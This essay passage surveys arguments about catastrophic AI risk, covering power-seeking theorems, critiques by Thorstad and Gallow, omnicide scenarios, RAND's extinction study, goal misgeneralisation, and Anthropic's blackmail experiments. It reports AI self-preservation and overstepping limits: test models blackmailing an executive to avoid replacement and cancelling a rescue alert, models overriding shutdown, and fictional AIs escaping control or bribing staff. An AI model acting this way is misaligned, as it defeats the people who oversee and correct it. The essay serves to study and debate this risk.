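The main theorem assumes a fixed objective, chosen before the system learns about its environment. A designer could keep correcting the objective as problems appear, or the system could ask about outcomes it was unsure of. Marklund and colleagues consider this promising. But *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) points out that a system continually trained for human approval may be maximising long-term approval, which is another proxy. Hibbard's plan to reward agreement had the same weakness.

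The system must also know its environment almost completely. In the cancer example, it would have to know what every compound does in every body. Javorsky's doubts about simulating even one person suggest that a real drug-design system would fall well short of this.

The theorem assumes that the system's score depends only on outcomes. It doesn't apply if the system imitates human chemists or follows a firm rule against poisoning people. But a company can reward a system for finding a cure that no human knows how to make, and imitation can't easily produce such a cure.

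Finally, the system must optimise fully. Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective that modern AI companies produce, but they don't claim that the results apply to the companies' products. Developers usually stop training early and release a system that no longer learns. Such a system doesn't explicitly maximise an objective, though Marklund and colleagues leave open whether it might behave as if it did.

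Rejecting one of these conditions is a good answer to the theorem, but it doesn't prove safety. A system that searches well but imperfectly might fall anywhere in the table above.

### Theorems about seeking power

The system in Marklund and colleagues' model does harm without necessarily seeking power. Other theorems address power directly and are meant to give instrumental convergence a rigorous basis.

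Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published an early mathematical model of misspecified goals in 2015. Their model divides the universe into regions, and a superintelligent agent moves resources between them. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, it will strip that region whenever it can use the resources to gain more elsewhere. Even if it does care, it will take the resources when the gain is large enough. For example, if the agent can lose at most 10 units of value from anything that happens in the human region, and it can gain 11 elsewhere by stripping that region, it won't leave the region alone. This is the reasoning behind Muehlhauser's pi calculator.

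Alexander Turner and four colleagues published the best-known theorems in 2021, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state as roughly how well the agent could expect to do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have. Suppose a fair coin flip for each state decides whether it is worth 0 or 1. An agent that is switched off stays in one state forever, so the power of that state is 1/2. An agent that can move freely among three states can get a reward of 1 unless all three are worth 0, so the power of each is 7/8.

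Turner and his colleagues prove that states with more options have at least as much power for most reward functions, and that keeping options open tends to be optimal. To see what "most" means, suppose an agent can either switch itself off or go through a door to three other states, and can stay forever in whichever state it chooses. If you shuffle four different rewards among these four final states, the highest reward is behind the door in three-quarters of the shuffles. With 99 states behind the door, the figure rises to 99%. So a far-sighted agent usually avoids being switched off. The result about keeping options open covers only choices that lead to places the agent couldn't otherwise reach, so it generally doesn't apply to a step the agent can undo.

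Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends these results to many agents that don't optimise perfectly and shows that the tendency gets stronger as more power is at stake. Turner puts the chance that misaligned AI will wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70%, but he says he hasn't set out the full case for this, and he doesn't derive the number from any theorem in the dissertation. He is more cautious about his invented scenarios, which he calls "implausibly specific".

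### Thorstad's objections

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts the mathematics but doubts that it supports the argument for catastrophe. He separates three claims that people often confuse: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents will pursue power, and that many agents will pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe needs the last claim, which doesn't follow from the first. Thorstad could use more money, for instance, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he cares about other things too.

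Turner and his colleagues come closest to the last claim when they suggest that agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they call this a conjecture. They also define power much more broadly than usual. In their sense, an agent that wants to save whales seeks power when it puts itself in a better position to do so. An agent that wants most of all to be switched off can switch itself off.

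In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) also objects to counting shuffled rewards, because how a system would behave with shuffled values is little evidence of how it will behave with the values that training gives it. He calls this problem "motivational inertness". Suppose he values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, most shuffles favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one.

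This is a good objection to using the theorems as a forecast, since developers don't assign rewards at random. But developers do make mistakes, and if those mistakes were anything like random shuffles, more of them would produce systems that avoid shutdown than systems that seek it. How closely real training errors resemble shuffles depends on how training works, and can't be determined from the theorems.

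One of Thorstad's examples is Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland replaces the single "off" state and is large enough, Turner's theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If that is right, designers have an easy fix: they can offer their systems Dreamland. If instead a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states doesn't matter, and the original argument about shutdown loses its support too. Either way, the result depends on whether the modeller describes being switched off as one state or as thousands.

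He has a simpler answer to Benson-Tilsen and Soares. He finds it unsurprising that an agent strips resources from regions it doesn't care about, just as he cares little about coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. But the designers choose how much the human region counts, and if they make it count for a lot, the agent will move resources into it. The designers would still have to specify what counts as a good result for the people who live there, which is the problem that Marklund and colleagues study.

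Thorstad also discusses a grimmer cancer story by Russell, in which an AI gives every living person tumours to test cures faster. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The refusal is weak evidence about how a more capable system trained to maximise a score would behave.

### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants the pessimists one of their most disputed assumptions by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He then asks whether rationality alone makes some choices more likely than others. If Sia has *n* options, she is biased toward an option when the probability that she chooses it is above 1/*n*.

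Gallow finds that Sia tends to leave less to chance, to preserve her current desires and to choose acts that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or acquiring resources. For example, if all she wants is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, taking over the world first would delay her.

Like Thorstad, he distinguishes what would be useful to have from what makes sense to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he doesn't try to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail. He also warns against assuming that pursuing such things would have only minor downsides for a superintelligence. A downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says that Sia's would be minor is already guessing at her desires.

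Gallow and Turner agree that random goals favour keeping options open, but they disagree about survival. This may be partly because Turner's example has only one "off" state, whereas Gallow's Sia has desires about whole worlds and can care about what happens after she is gone. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) also disputes the bias towards preserving desires, arguing that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

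Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence. This conclusion is about random desires, so it doesn't show that trained systems will be safe. Training could produce a stronger or weaker desire for resources than chance would. The cancer system would have a particular goal that gave it a reason to poison people, whatever most possible agents would do.

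### Could any model test the extinction claim?

Kovarik and colleagues examine what a model would need to be informative about the hypothesis that virtually any goal, "pursued to the extreme, will result in the extinction of humanity". They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. It concerns unlimited optimisation, which may never be possible.

They compare the problem to a dispute over whether a rocket will reach the Moon, in which one person says it will miss because the Moon moves. A model can get many details wrong and still help settle the dispute, but it must include the Moon's motion.

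The argument for extinction that they examine is that people can't specify their values perfectly, that a powerful agent with a slightly wrong goal will take the world apart for resources, that humans can't survive this, and that restrictions won't stop it. A model that tests this argument needs at least these features:

- Ideas such as "human" and "harm" can't be basic parts of the model. A model with one button for "help" and another for "harm" has assumed away the difficulty.
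- The agent must be able to change or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction. A boat-racing game in which the boat can crash isn't enough.
- The agent must have some way around restrictions, such as persuading people, copying itself, tampering with whatever enforces the restriction, or exploiting something its designers didn't foresee.

They illustrate the last feature with a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It might erase the chalk, build a helper without that order, or persuade someone to let it out.

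Researchers must also have at least tried to make the model realistic. For a proof, experts must be able to find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and show that it is nearly optimal. Some versions of poker are simple enough for this, but the real world isn't. Each feature makes the model harder to analyse, so a model with all of them may be too complex for any proof. Experiments might require building the dangerous system first. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the risk might be invisible to current scientific methods, whether or not it is real.

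The theorems in this section fit that pattern. Turner's agent moves through a few states that it can't dismantle, and none of them contains people. The outcomes in Marklund and colleagues' model could represent anything, including extinction, but the model has no off switch for the system to get around. The proofs are possible partly because the models leave these things out.

If a rigorous test is out of reach whether or not the danger is real, the lack of proof isn't evidence for or against it. The argument therefore supports neither caution nor scepticism about the risk, though it does support scepticism towards anyone who claims to have derived a precise probability of extinction from a formal model. A case for caution would need a further principle about how to act when a test is impossible and the stakes are high. That principle would also have to explain why we should worry about AI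 and not about every other disaster that nobody can test.

The argument for invisibility is tentative. Kovarik and colleagues haven't proved that every suitable model is too complex, and their rocket example mentions a world where nobody has yet invented calculus. They also think people might split the question into smaller parts and study each separately. Marklund and colleagues' theorem comes close to addressing one of those parts, since it deals almost entirely with how hard it is to specify a goal. If somebody showed that a few thousand rules were enough to separate tolerable futures from terrible ones, the first step of this argument for extinction would fail, even if nobody could model the rest.

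## Must a scenario say how everyone dies?

The extinction argument that Kovarik and colleagues examined includes the claim that people couldn't survive a powerful agent taking the world apart for resources. Many people who hear this want to know exactly how everyone would die. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) recalls an AI investor's complaint that "the doomers never describe in convincing detail how things will go bad".

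The investor reasonably wanted a *pathway*, meaning one specific causal sequence from an AI system's action to a catastrophe. If somebody told you that your house would burn down, you'd ask what would start the fire. You might buy a smoke alarm without an answer, but only because you already know that houses burn down.

Some people who worry about AI try to supply a pathway. Others say they don't need one, and a few do both.

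### Five kinds of omnicide

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the Berkeley AI researcher Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, directly answers the question "But how?". It defines omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, sorts the ways it could happen by who, if anyone, intends to kill, and tells one story for each.

| Who intends to kill | Story | How people die |
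|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and take over most jobs, spending and votes | Solar panels and machinery replace farms, and most people starve |
| States | Countries trade less and let drones enforce preset "red lines" | Automatic retaliation escalates into a world war |
| Institutions | Robotics companies with their own factories and fleets fight governments | One company releases a disease and tries to bargain with a vaccine that only it holds, but the bargaining fails |
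| Individuals | People rehearse atrocities in simulated worlds, and some decide to commit them | A small group launches an attack it has practised |
| An AI system | A social media system obtains a more general AI to protect itself | A war kills many people, and the machines later use the survivors as raw material |

If a government sets out to kill its enemies and the war kills nearly everybody, Critch and Tsimerman count that as intentional, even if the government didn't intend to kill everyone. They put an event that fits several categories into the first one it matches.

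The first story differs most from the cancer-drug scenario, because no person or machine in it wants anyone dead. People grow fond of their robots and campaign for robot rights. The robots become the main producers and consumers, so farmland becomes worth more for solar panels than for food. By the time people protest, they have little money and few votes.

In the last story, society does take precautions. A strong taboo stops companies from letting general AI systems affect anyone who hasn't consented, so they keep these systems in special facilities. Narrower systems operate freely because people assume they have no goals. But one of them has learned something like a wish to survive from imitating people, and it bribes and frightens an employee into copying a general system for it.

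The five categories cover every case by construction, so their completeness doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. You could classify every way the Moon might be destroyed according to who intended it, without making its destruction any more likely. Blocking one scenario also doesn't block its whole category, since each category contains countless other pathways.

The stories also explain who would kill everyone and why much better than they explain how. In the story about individuals, the group practises in a simulator until it has solved every problem with its plan, but readers never learn what the plan is. The story about robotics companies ends with the death of "most humans", which could leave billions alive. Critch and Tsimerman give fairly good how-possibly explanations of the politics that might lead to a disaster, but someone who doubts that any weapon could reach everybody will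 still doubt it after reading them.

### Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a much longer story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A company called Galvanic builds an AI called Sable, which reasons in a form that people can't easily read. Sable works out that it could get more of what it wants outside the company's control, so it escapes and gathers money and computers. Later it releases a disease that gives people cancer. People then need AI to develop treatments and do the work of those who are sick or dead, so they give Sable more computers and machines. Eventually Sable no longer needs people, and it uses the planet for its own purposes.

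This pathway avoids two weaknesses of the cancer drug scenario. It doesn't depend on nearly everyone choosing to take the same product. It also deals with the objection that an AI would need people to supply its electricity and chips, because Sable keeps enough of them alive until machines can replace them. But Sable would have to escape unnoticed, run a biological programme and build an economy of machines, and each step is open to dispute.

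Yudkowsky and Soares are confident about the ending, but they offer the story as one way events could lead to it, not a prediction.

A specific story can also make the risk less convincing. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that people who find it implausible that a machine would escape human control often dismiss the whole risk. He thinks this is a mistake, because his main worry is the destructive power advanced AI would provide, whether people or machines use it. Kaufman made a similar complaint in 2017.

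### Losing to a stronger chess player

Yudkowsky has long used chess to explain why he doesn't think he has to say how an AI would kill everyone. If you play a grandmaster, you can't predict their moves, because if you could, you'd be able to play just as well. But you can still predict that you'll lose.

Chess players can put a number on this. The Elo rating system gives each player a rating based on past results. If your opponent's rating is *d* points above yours, your opponent's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

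*E* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>).

Under the Elo rating system, a chess player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of about 91%, and one with an 800-point lead has an expected score of 99%. The formula calculates this from the difference in ratings, without any information about which moves will be played.

We can know how something will end without knowing how it will get there. A critic is therefore wrong to argue, "You can't tell me how I'd lose, so I won't."

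But the ratings come from a huge number of games. If all you knew about your opponent was a friend's claim that she was brilliant, the formula wouldn't help you. We have no record of conflicts between humanity and a superintelligence. The closest substitute may be our treatment of other species, where the results are mixed. People have driven many large animals to extinction, often without meaning to, but have mostly failed to get rid of rats and mosquitoes despite decades of trying. Intelligence clearly helps, but so do large numbers, fast breeding and living in many places.

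In chess, both sides start with the same pieces. Strong players sometimes remove one of their own to give a weaker player a head start, and if the head start is large enough, the weaker player wins. In a conflict with an AI, people would start with control of the power stations, factories and armies. How much of that advantage they'd keep depends on how much control they had already handed over, which can't be determined by comparing their intelligence with the AI's.

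Chess also differs from a real conflict in having fixed rules, though this difference doesn't clearly favour either side. In a real conflict, a superintelligence might invent a new technology, but people might be able to unplug it partway through.

Chess also rewards pure thought more than most activities do. AlphaZero could master it by playing against itself because the rules completely define the game. Medicine requires observation as well. Nielsen points out that you couldn't deduce how the human body works from a perfect theory of physics, even with unlimited computing power, because the body is partly the result of evolutionary accidents. He expects a superintelligence to do best where people already have very accurate theories. A plan that relies on mathematics or software therefore seems more like chess than a plan that relies on a new drug does.

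Finally, everyone knows what a chess opponent wants, but to apply the comparison to AI, you must already believe that the system wants something incompatible with human survival. People could also lose to the system and survive with no say in anything, which could still count as an existential catastrophe if they never recovered.

The chess comparison is therefore a good reply to someone who accepts that a hostile and vastly more capable system exists but won't worry until somebody lists its moves. It has little force against someone who doubts that such a system will exist, or that intelligence would give it enough of an advantage.

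### Nielsen's persuasion paradoxes

Nielsen sees a further problem with demanding a pathway, which is that a plan a person can spell out in full doesn't, by definition, require superhuman intelligence. Novelists have a similar difficulty writing characters much cleverer than themselves. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge called this difficulty "an opaque wall across the future". Nielsen adds that we can still predict a little about a superintelligence, since it couldn't break the laws of physics or prove that 2 + 2 = 5.

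The paradox is slightly overstated, because describing a plan is easier than carrying it out. Anyone can describe winning over 10,000 officials in one night by finding the perfect argument for each, but no person could do it. The paradox applies best to plans that depend on a clever idea, because a writer who can state the idea has already had it.

It also limits what a critic can conclude from a flawed scenario. A hole in the cancer-drug scenario is something Wiblin overlooked, and a much more capable planner might not have overlooked it. But this doesn't show that a better plan exists, because some problems have no solution, even for a superintelligence.

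Even if people could carry out the plan themselves, AI may still matter, because very few people are both willing and able to do it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited more than 10,000 people, some with scientific training, and its leaders tried to bring about an apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons. They killed dozens of people and hurt thousands, but came nowhere near causing one. Nielsen fears that advanced AI would "greatly increase the supply of apocalyptic competence".

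That makes a convincing pathway dangerous to publish, which is another of Nielsen's paradoxes. Exact, believable steps strengthen the argument, but they also make it more useful to somebody like Aum's leaders. He therefore thinks the vagueness that annoyed the investor is "something to celebrate and preserve".

Even a hint can be risky. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a bomb was so simple that he didn't want to describe it. After McPhee published the remark, at least two people came up with plausible designs of their own. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built one.

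Someone who knows of no pathway might also say, "I know how it could happen, but I can't tell you." Specialists could check such a claim in private, though everyone else would have to trust them. Sometimes a general description is enough. In 2024, many scientists who had worked on parts of mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules) publicly gave up the work and explained in *Science* why such organisms might spread unchecked. Other experts could examine that explanation without anyone first creating the organisms.

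Their decision also illustrates Nielsen's remaining paradox, that a strong enough argument for a catastrophe may lead people to prevent it. He imagines somebody proving around 1940 that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. People would then have been much less likely to build the bomb.

Nielsen says all three paradoxes would hold even if worries about AI were "total baloney". The paradoxes explain why a good pathway would be hard to find in print, but aren't evidence that one exists.

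### RAND tries to find a pathway

According to *Extinction of the human species*, to cause extinction a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond in time. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema article by Blake Richards and his co-authors, calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, partly because the AI would have to overcome many physical limits.

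In 2025 a team at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined some of those limits. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, were sceptical at first. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then tried to disprove it.

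This was a sensible design, since one good scenario would refute the hypothesis. The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. It also ignored anything short of extinction, including the collapse of civilisation. The results therefore don't conflict with Critch and Tsimerman's story about a war between states, in which a few people survive.

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examines nuclear war, pathogens and climate change because people commonly regard them as existential risks. The report refers to the climate change scenario as malicious geoengineering, a deliberate attempt to overheat the planet.

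The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them. Even if an AI could launch them all, Vermeer expects that some people would survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter, and might rebuild the population.

A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000 out of 8 billion, it would have to kill 99.99995%. He still calls a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, because he thinks engineered diseases could probably kill nearly everyone they reached. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to kill them another way. The report is more cautious. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, it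 says the team couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but couldn't rule it out.

Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles, but geoengineering could. Industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries, and enough of them would leave nowhere for people to live. The report calls this a true extinction threat that could falsify the team's hypothesis, but says it's unclear how AI would play a key part in causing it.

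So the threat that came closest to refuting the hypothesis is the one in which AI has the least obvious role. The team had found a way that everyone could die, but little reason to think AI would be responsible.

Vermeer lists four things that an AI would need in all three cases. It would have to adopt the goal of causing extinction, gain control of the relevant physical systems, both persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep running after the people who maintained it had died. The last is hard because the AI would still have to deal with the survivors after society had collapsed. Vermeer thinks it is plausible that somebody could build a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

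Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current AI systems incapable of making humanity lose control. Axios adds that they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown, though it also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own.

A system can kill people deliberately without caring about extinction for its own sake. The cancer system or Muehlhauser's pi calculator, for example, could adopt extinction as a step towards its own goal. The requirement for an extinction objective is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, even if, as Vermeer says, none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident.

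Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to cause, but says it is "not absurd" to think AI could do it. He doesn't think this justifies stopping AI development, because people would lose benefits they care about to avoid a highly uncertain risk. He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most dangerous greenhouse gases, improve pandemic surveillance and invest in AI safety research. Most of these measures would be worthwhile even if AI never turned against people.

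The word "conclusively" made the study's hypothesis hard to refute, since failing to rule out a scenario doesn't show that it is conclusive. Three cases also can't establish that no such scenario exists. The nuclear result is the most useful because it gives specific reasons why a familiar story about AI probably wouldn't end in extinction. Anyone who still defends that story has to explain what happens to the survivors.

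### Unknown technologies

All three of RAND's threats use things that people already know how to make or can foresee, but a superintelligence might discover something else. Nielsen calls the worst possibility a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple way to destroy the world. He asks whether the universe allows such a recipe and, if so, whether an AI could find it. Separating these questions avoids the usual argument about godlike machines, because the first is only about physics and existing technology.

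In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, the recipe is ice-nine, a form of ice that is solid at room temperature and freezes any water it touches, so one crystal is enough to freeze the oceans. A common reply is that if ice-nine could exist, a crystal would have formed in the oceans by chance long ago. Nielsen finds this only partly reassuring, because chance may never have produced an arrangement of molecules that somebody could design on purpose.

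He also gives real examples of small causes with enormous effects. About 2.4 billion years ago, some bacteria evolved a form of photosynthesis that released oxygen, which very likely poisoned much of the other life on Earth. One person can also start a fire at no cost and cause billions of dollars of damage. In the United States in 2014, fires caused about $55 billion in losses, and people spent another $273 billion protecting themselves. But fire is also evidence that people can contain such destruction if they have thousands of years to learn how and are willing to pay for it.

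Nobody knows of a recipe for ruin. Nielsen thinks one probably exists, but an acquaintance he greatly respects thinks this is extremely unlikely, and Nielsen admits that neither of them can prove it. Even if one exists, people and machines might never find it, despite doing far more science than they do now.

### Slow loss of control

In RAND's scenarios, the AI also attacks while people still run the world. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that killing everyone would be much easier for an AI that was already in charge. It could order some people to kill others, as many governments have done. It would also have no reason to hurry, so hiding on an island would only delay a community's death.

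This is a good objection to Vermeer's point about isolated survivors. It is easy to believe that an AI could kill us once it controlled us, but the difficulty is then to explain how it took control.

The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* describes the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's view that AI might cause many smaller harms that gradually weaken society, until some critical event leads to a collapse it can't recover from. She sees no inherent reason to think this less likely than a single decisive attack, though she says the idea needs more support. Critch and Tsimerman's story about robots and farmland follows a similar pattern. RAND concluded that extinction would require an intention to cause it, but the team examined only three threats, so its conclusion doesn't rule out that story.

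### Which side does the gap favour?

In one narrow sense, the gaps in RAND's study favour the people who are worried. If RAND was right about nuclear weapons, pathogens and greenhouse gases, including other methods could raise the chance that at least one works but couldn't lower it.

But unknown technologies might add almost nothing to the risk, because they would also include defences, such as faster vaccines or better ways to detect an attack, that could make RAND's three threats less dangerous. Nielsen warns that defence doesn't always keep up with attack, and that nuclear weapons are simple compared with anything that might stop them. His warning is a reason to doubt that new defences would cancel out new threats, but it doesn't measure the difference between them.

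Critics sometimes treat RAND's result as if it covered every possible method, and defenders sometimes assume that a method nobody has examined has been shown to work. Defenders who appeal to an unknown technology need a general reason to expect it. Otherwise, it is unclear what could count against their claim.

When people lose control slowly, the most important factor is how much power they still have. A slow process gives them more chances to notice the loss and respond while they can still change course, but after that the extra time helps the AI.

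## What real AI systems have done

No AI system has taken control of the world, slowly or suddenly. But real systems have done some of the smaller things the scenarios describe, such as pursuing the wrong target, deceiving people and breaking into other organisations' computers. These events are much stronger evidence for some steps of a scenario than for others.

### Wrong targets in medicine

American hospitals use software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues examined one widely used system in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (*Science*, 2019). The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest need, but the developers had trained the software to predict each patient's cost. Cost is a reasonable proxy for need, since sick people usually cost more to treat,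 but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had more trouble getting care.

The software scored Black patients as healthier than they were. They made up 17.7% of the people it automatically selected for extra help, and would have made up 46.5% if equally sick people had received equal scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer had the software predict a combination of health and cost, the bias fell by 84%.

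In an older case, from the 1990s, a team trained several models on the records of pneumonia patients to predict who would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned that asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra attention saved many of them. A hospital that followed the model's rule would have sent them home, but the researchers caught the problem before it did any harm.

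Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, retold the story with several colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The most accurate model was a neural network. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it ranked the patient who died as higher risk 86% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler statistical model. The team chose the simpler model because nobody could inspect the network to find out whether it had learned the asthma rule or a worse one.

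In a more recent example, Shan Chen and colleagues asked five language models to write misleading medical notes (*When Helpfulness Backfires*, 2025). One such note would tell people to avoid Tylenol because of new side effects and take acetaminophen instead, although these are two names for the same drug. The models could match the names correctly, yet some complied every time. They refused much more often when the researchers told them they could refuse and should recall the facts first.

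These cases are good evidence that developers choose bad targets and that systems learn the wrong lesson from data. None of the systems planned or hid anything, so the cases are not evidence about whether a system would deceive a regulator. People found the errors by fairly ordinary means, such as comparing scores with medical records or reading a rule and noticing that it was absurd.

### How much an observation should change your mind

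Bayes' rule offers a way to weigh this sort of evidence. Take two simplified views about AI. On the worried view, companies will give very capable systems measurable targets, and the result will probably be a catastrophe. On the relaxed view, the systems will make mistakes, some of them serious, but people will correct them in time. Somebody who isn't sure which view is right can update like this:

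new odds = old odds × *P*(observation if the worried view is right) / *P*(observation if the relaxed view is right)

The fraction is called the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose you start by giving the worried view a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and then read about the hospital software. Both views imply that some company will eventually choose a bad target, so you might put the chance of seeing such a case at 95% on either view. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and your odds stay at 1 to 9. The size of the harm doesn't change this unless one view led you to expect more harm than the other.

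Suppose you see something that had a 60% chance of happening on the worried view and a 20% chance on the relaxed one. The likelihood ratio is 3, so your odds rise to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. These percentages are invented, and in practice people will argue about them, but how much the observation should have surprised each side is the right thing to argue about.

An observation can refute a narrow claim even if it doesn't make either broader view more or less plausible. For example, evidence from 2019 should have changed the mind of anyone who thought hospitals would quickly notice if their software had the wrong target.

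### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

The hospital software learned what its developers trained it to predict, so its error wasn't goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) collects several examples of that type of failure.

In one experiment, an agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which it didn't know at the start. During training, an expert partner visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went in a wrong order. The agent followed that too and lost points at the wrong spheres, even though it could observe its losses. Standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so the agent's skill at getting around obstacles made its score worse.

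When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Shah and colleagues don't count this as goal misgeneralisation, because the agent could no longer do anything useful. Under their definition, the system must still be able to do the intended task but behave in a way that fits some other goal. The definition doesn't require the system to want anything or to represent a goal internally.

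Another agent earned points by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was still bad at chopping, going faster always earned more points, so nothing in its experience distinguished "chop sustainably" from "chop as fast as possible". Once it became good at chopping, it cleared all the trees from most of its simulated worlds and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to hold back. In a version where cleared land never recovered, it drove the trees extinct. This example is the closest to the catastrophe scenarios because the agent's own growing competence, rather than a change made by someone else, put it in a new situation.

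Language models can make such errors too. The researchers gave one called Gopher ten sample conversations. In each, it asked a user for the values of two letters before doing a sum. When the researchers then asked it for 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was.

More varied training can fix the problem. An agent trained only on short games, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on longer games mostly switched to collecting apples, as its designers intended.

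These experiments show that a system can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens in commercial systems, since the researchers designed most of the examples to produce it.

### Blackmail in a fictional office

Unlike a tree-chopping program, a language model can deceive people. *Agentic Misalignment*, published by Anthropic in June 2025, tested 16 models from several developers. Each model played an email assistant at an invented company. In the best-known version, the model's goal was to advance American industrial competitiveness. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and that he was having an affair.

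In a simulated test, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed a fictional company executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The models behaved safely when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's.

Anthropic also wrote a more extreme version, in which an accident trapped the executive in a server room where he would soon die. The models could cancel the automatic alert that would bring help, and most did so in at least some runs. Anthropic called this set-up extremely contrived and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

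A month later, a team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, criticised how researchers interpret experiments like these. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compared the experiments with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe had delighted people by signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. But the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded everything that his own chimp, Nim, signed. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim's answers.

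Summerfield and colleagues criticized research on AI scheming for relying on anecdotes, often lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing software in terms that imply beliefs and desires. Their example of a misleading anecdote is the Taskrabbit story that opens 80,000 Hours' main article. A researcher suggested using Taskrabbit and also browsed the web for the model, which couldn't do so itself. Nobody has published the full transcript, so outsiders can't tell whether the model also received hints about lying.

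Critics also point out that an experiment's cover story strongly affects how sinister a model's behaviour seems. In some experiments, researchers tell a model to finish a set of maths problems and then to shut itself down, and it sometimes overrides the shutdown. Researchers could run an experiment with the same structure by telling a model to recommend one dessert and then telling it that another was better. If the model wavered between the two, nobody would call this a threat to humanity.

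Anthropic's researchers had themselves acknowledged that the blackmail scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Summerfield and colleagues compare such a model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly, since the performance doesn't show how the actor behaves at home.

This criticism rules out using the 96% as a forecast, because the figure describes one story and a small change to that story could change it a lot. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. The criticism is weaker against the claim that models can produce blackmail without anyone asking for it, a claim Summerfield and colleagues accept. The models' safe behavior in Anthropic's control runs also suggests that the threat and the conflict made a difference.

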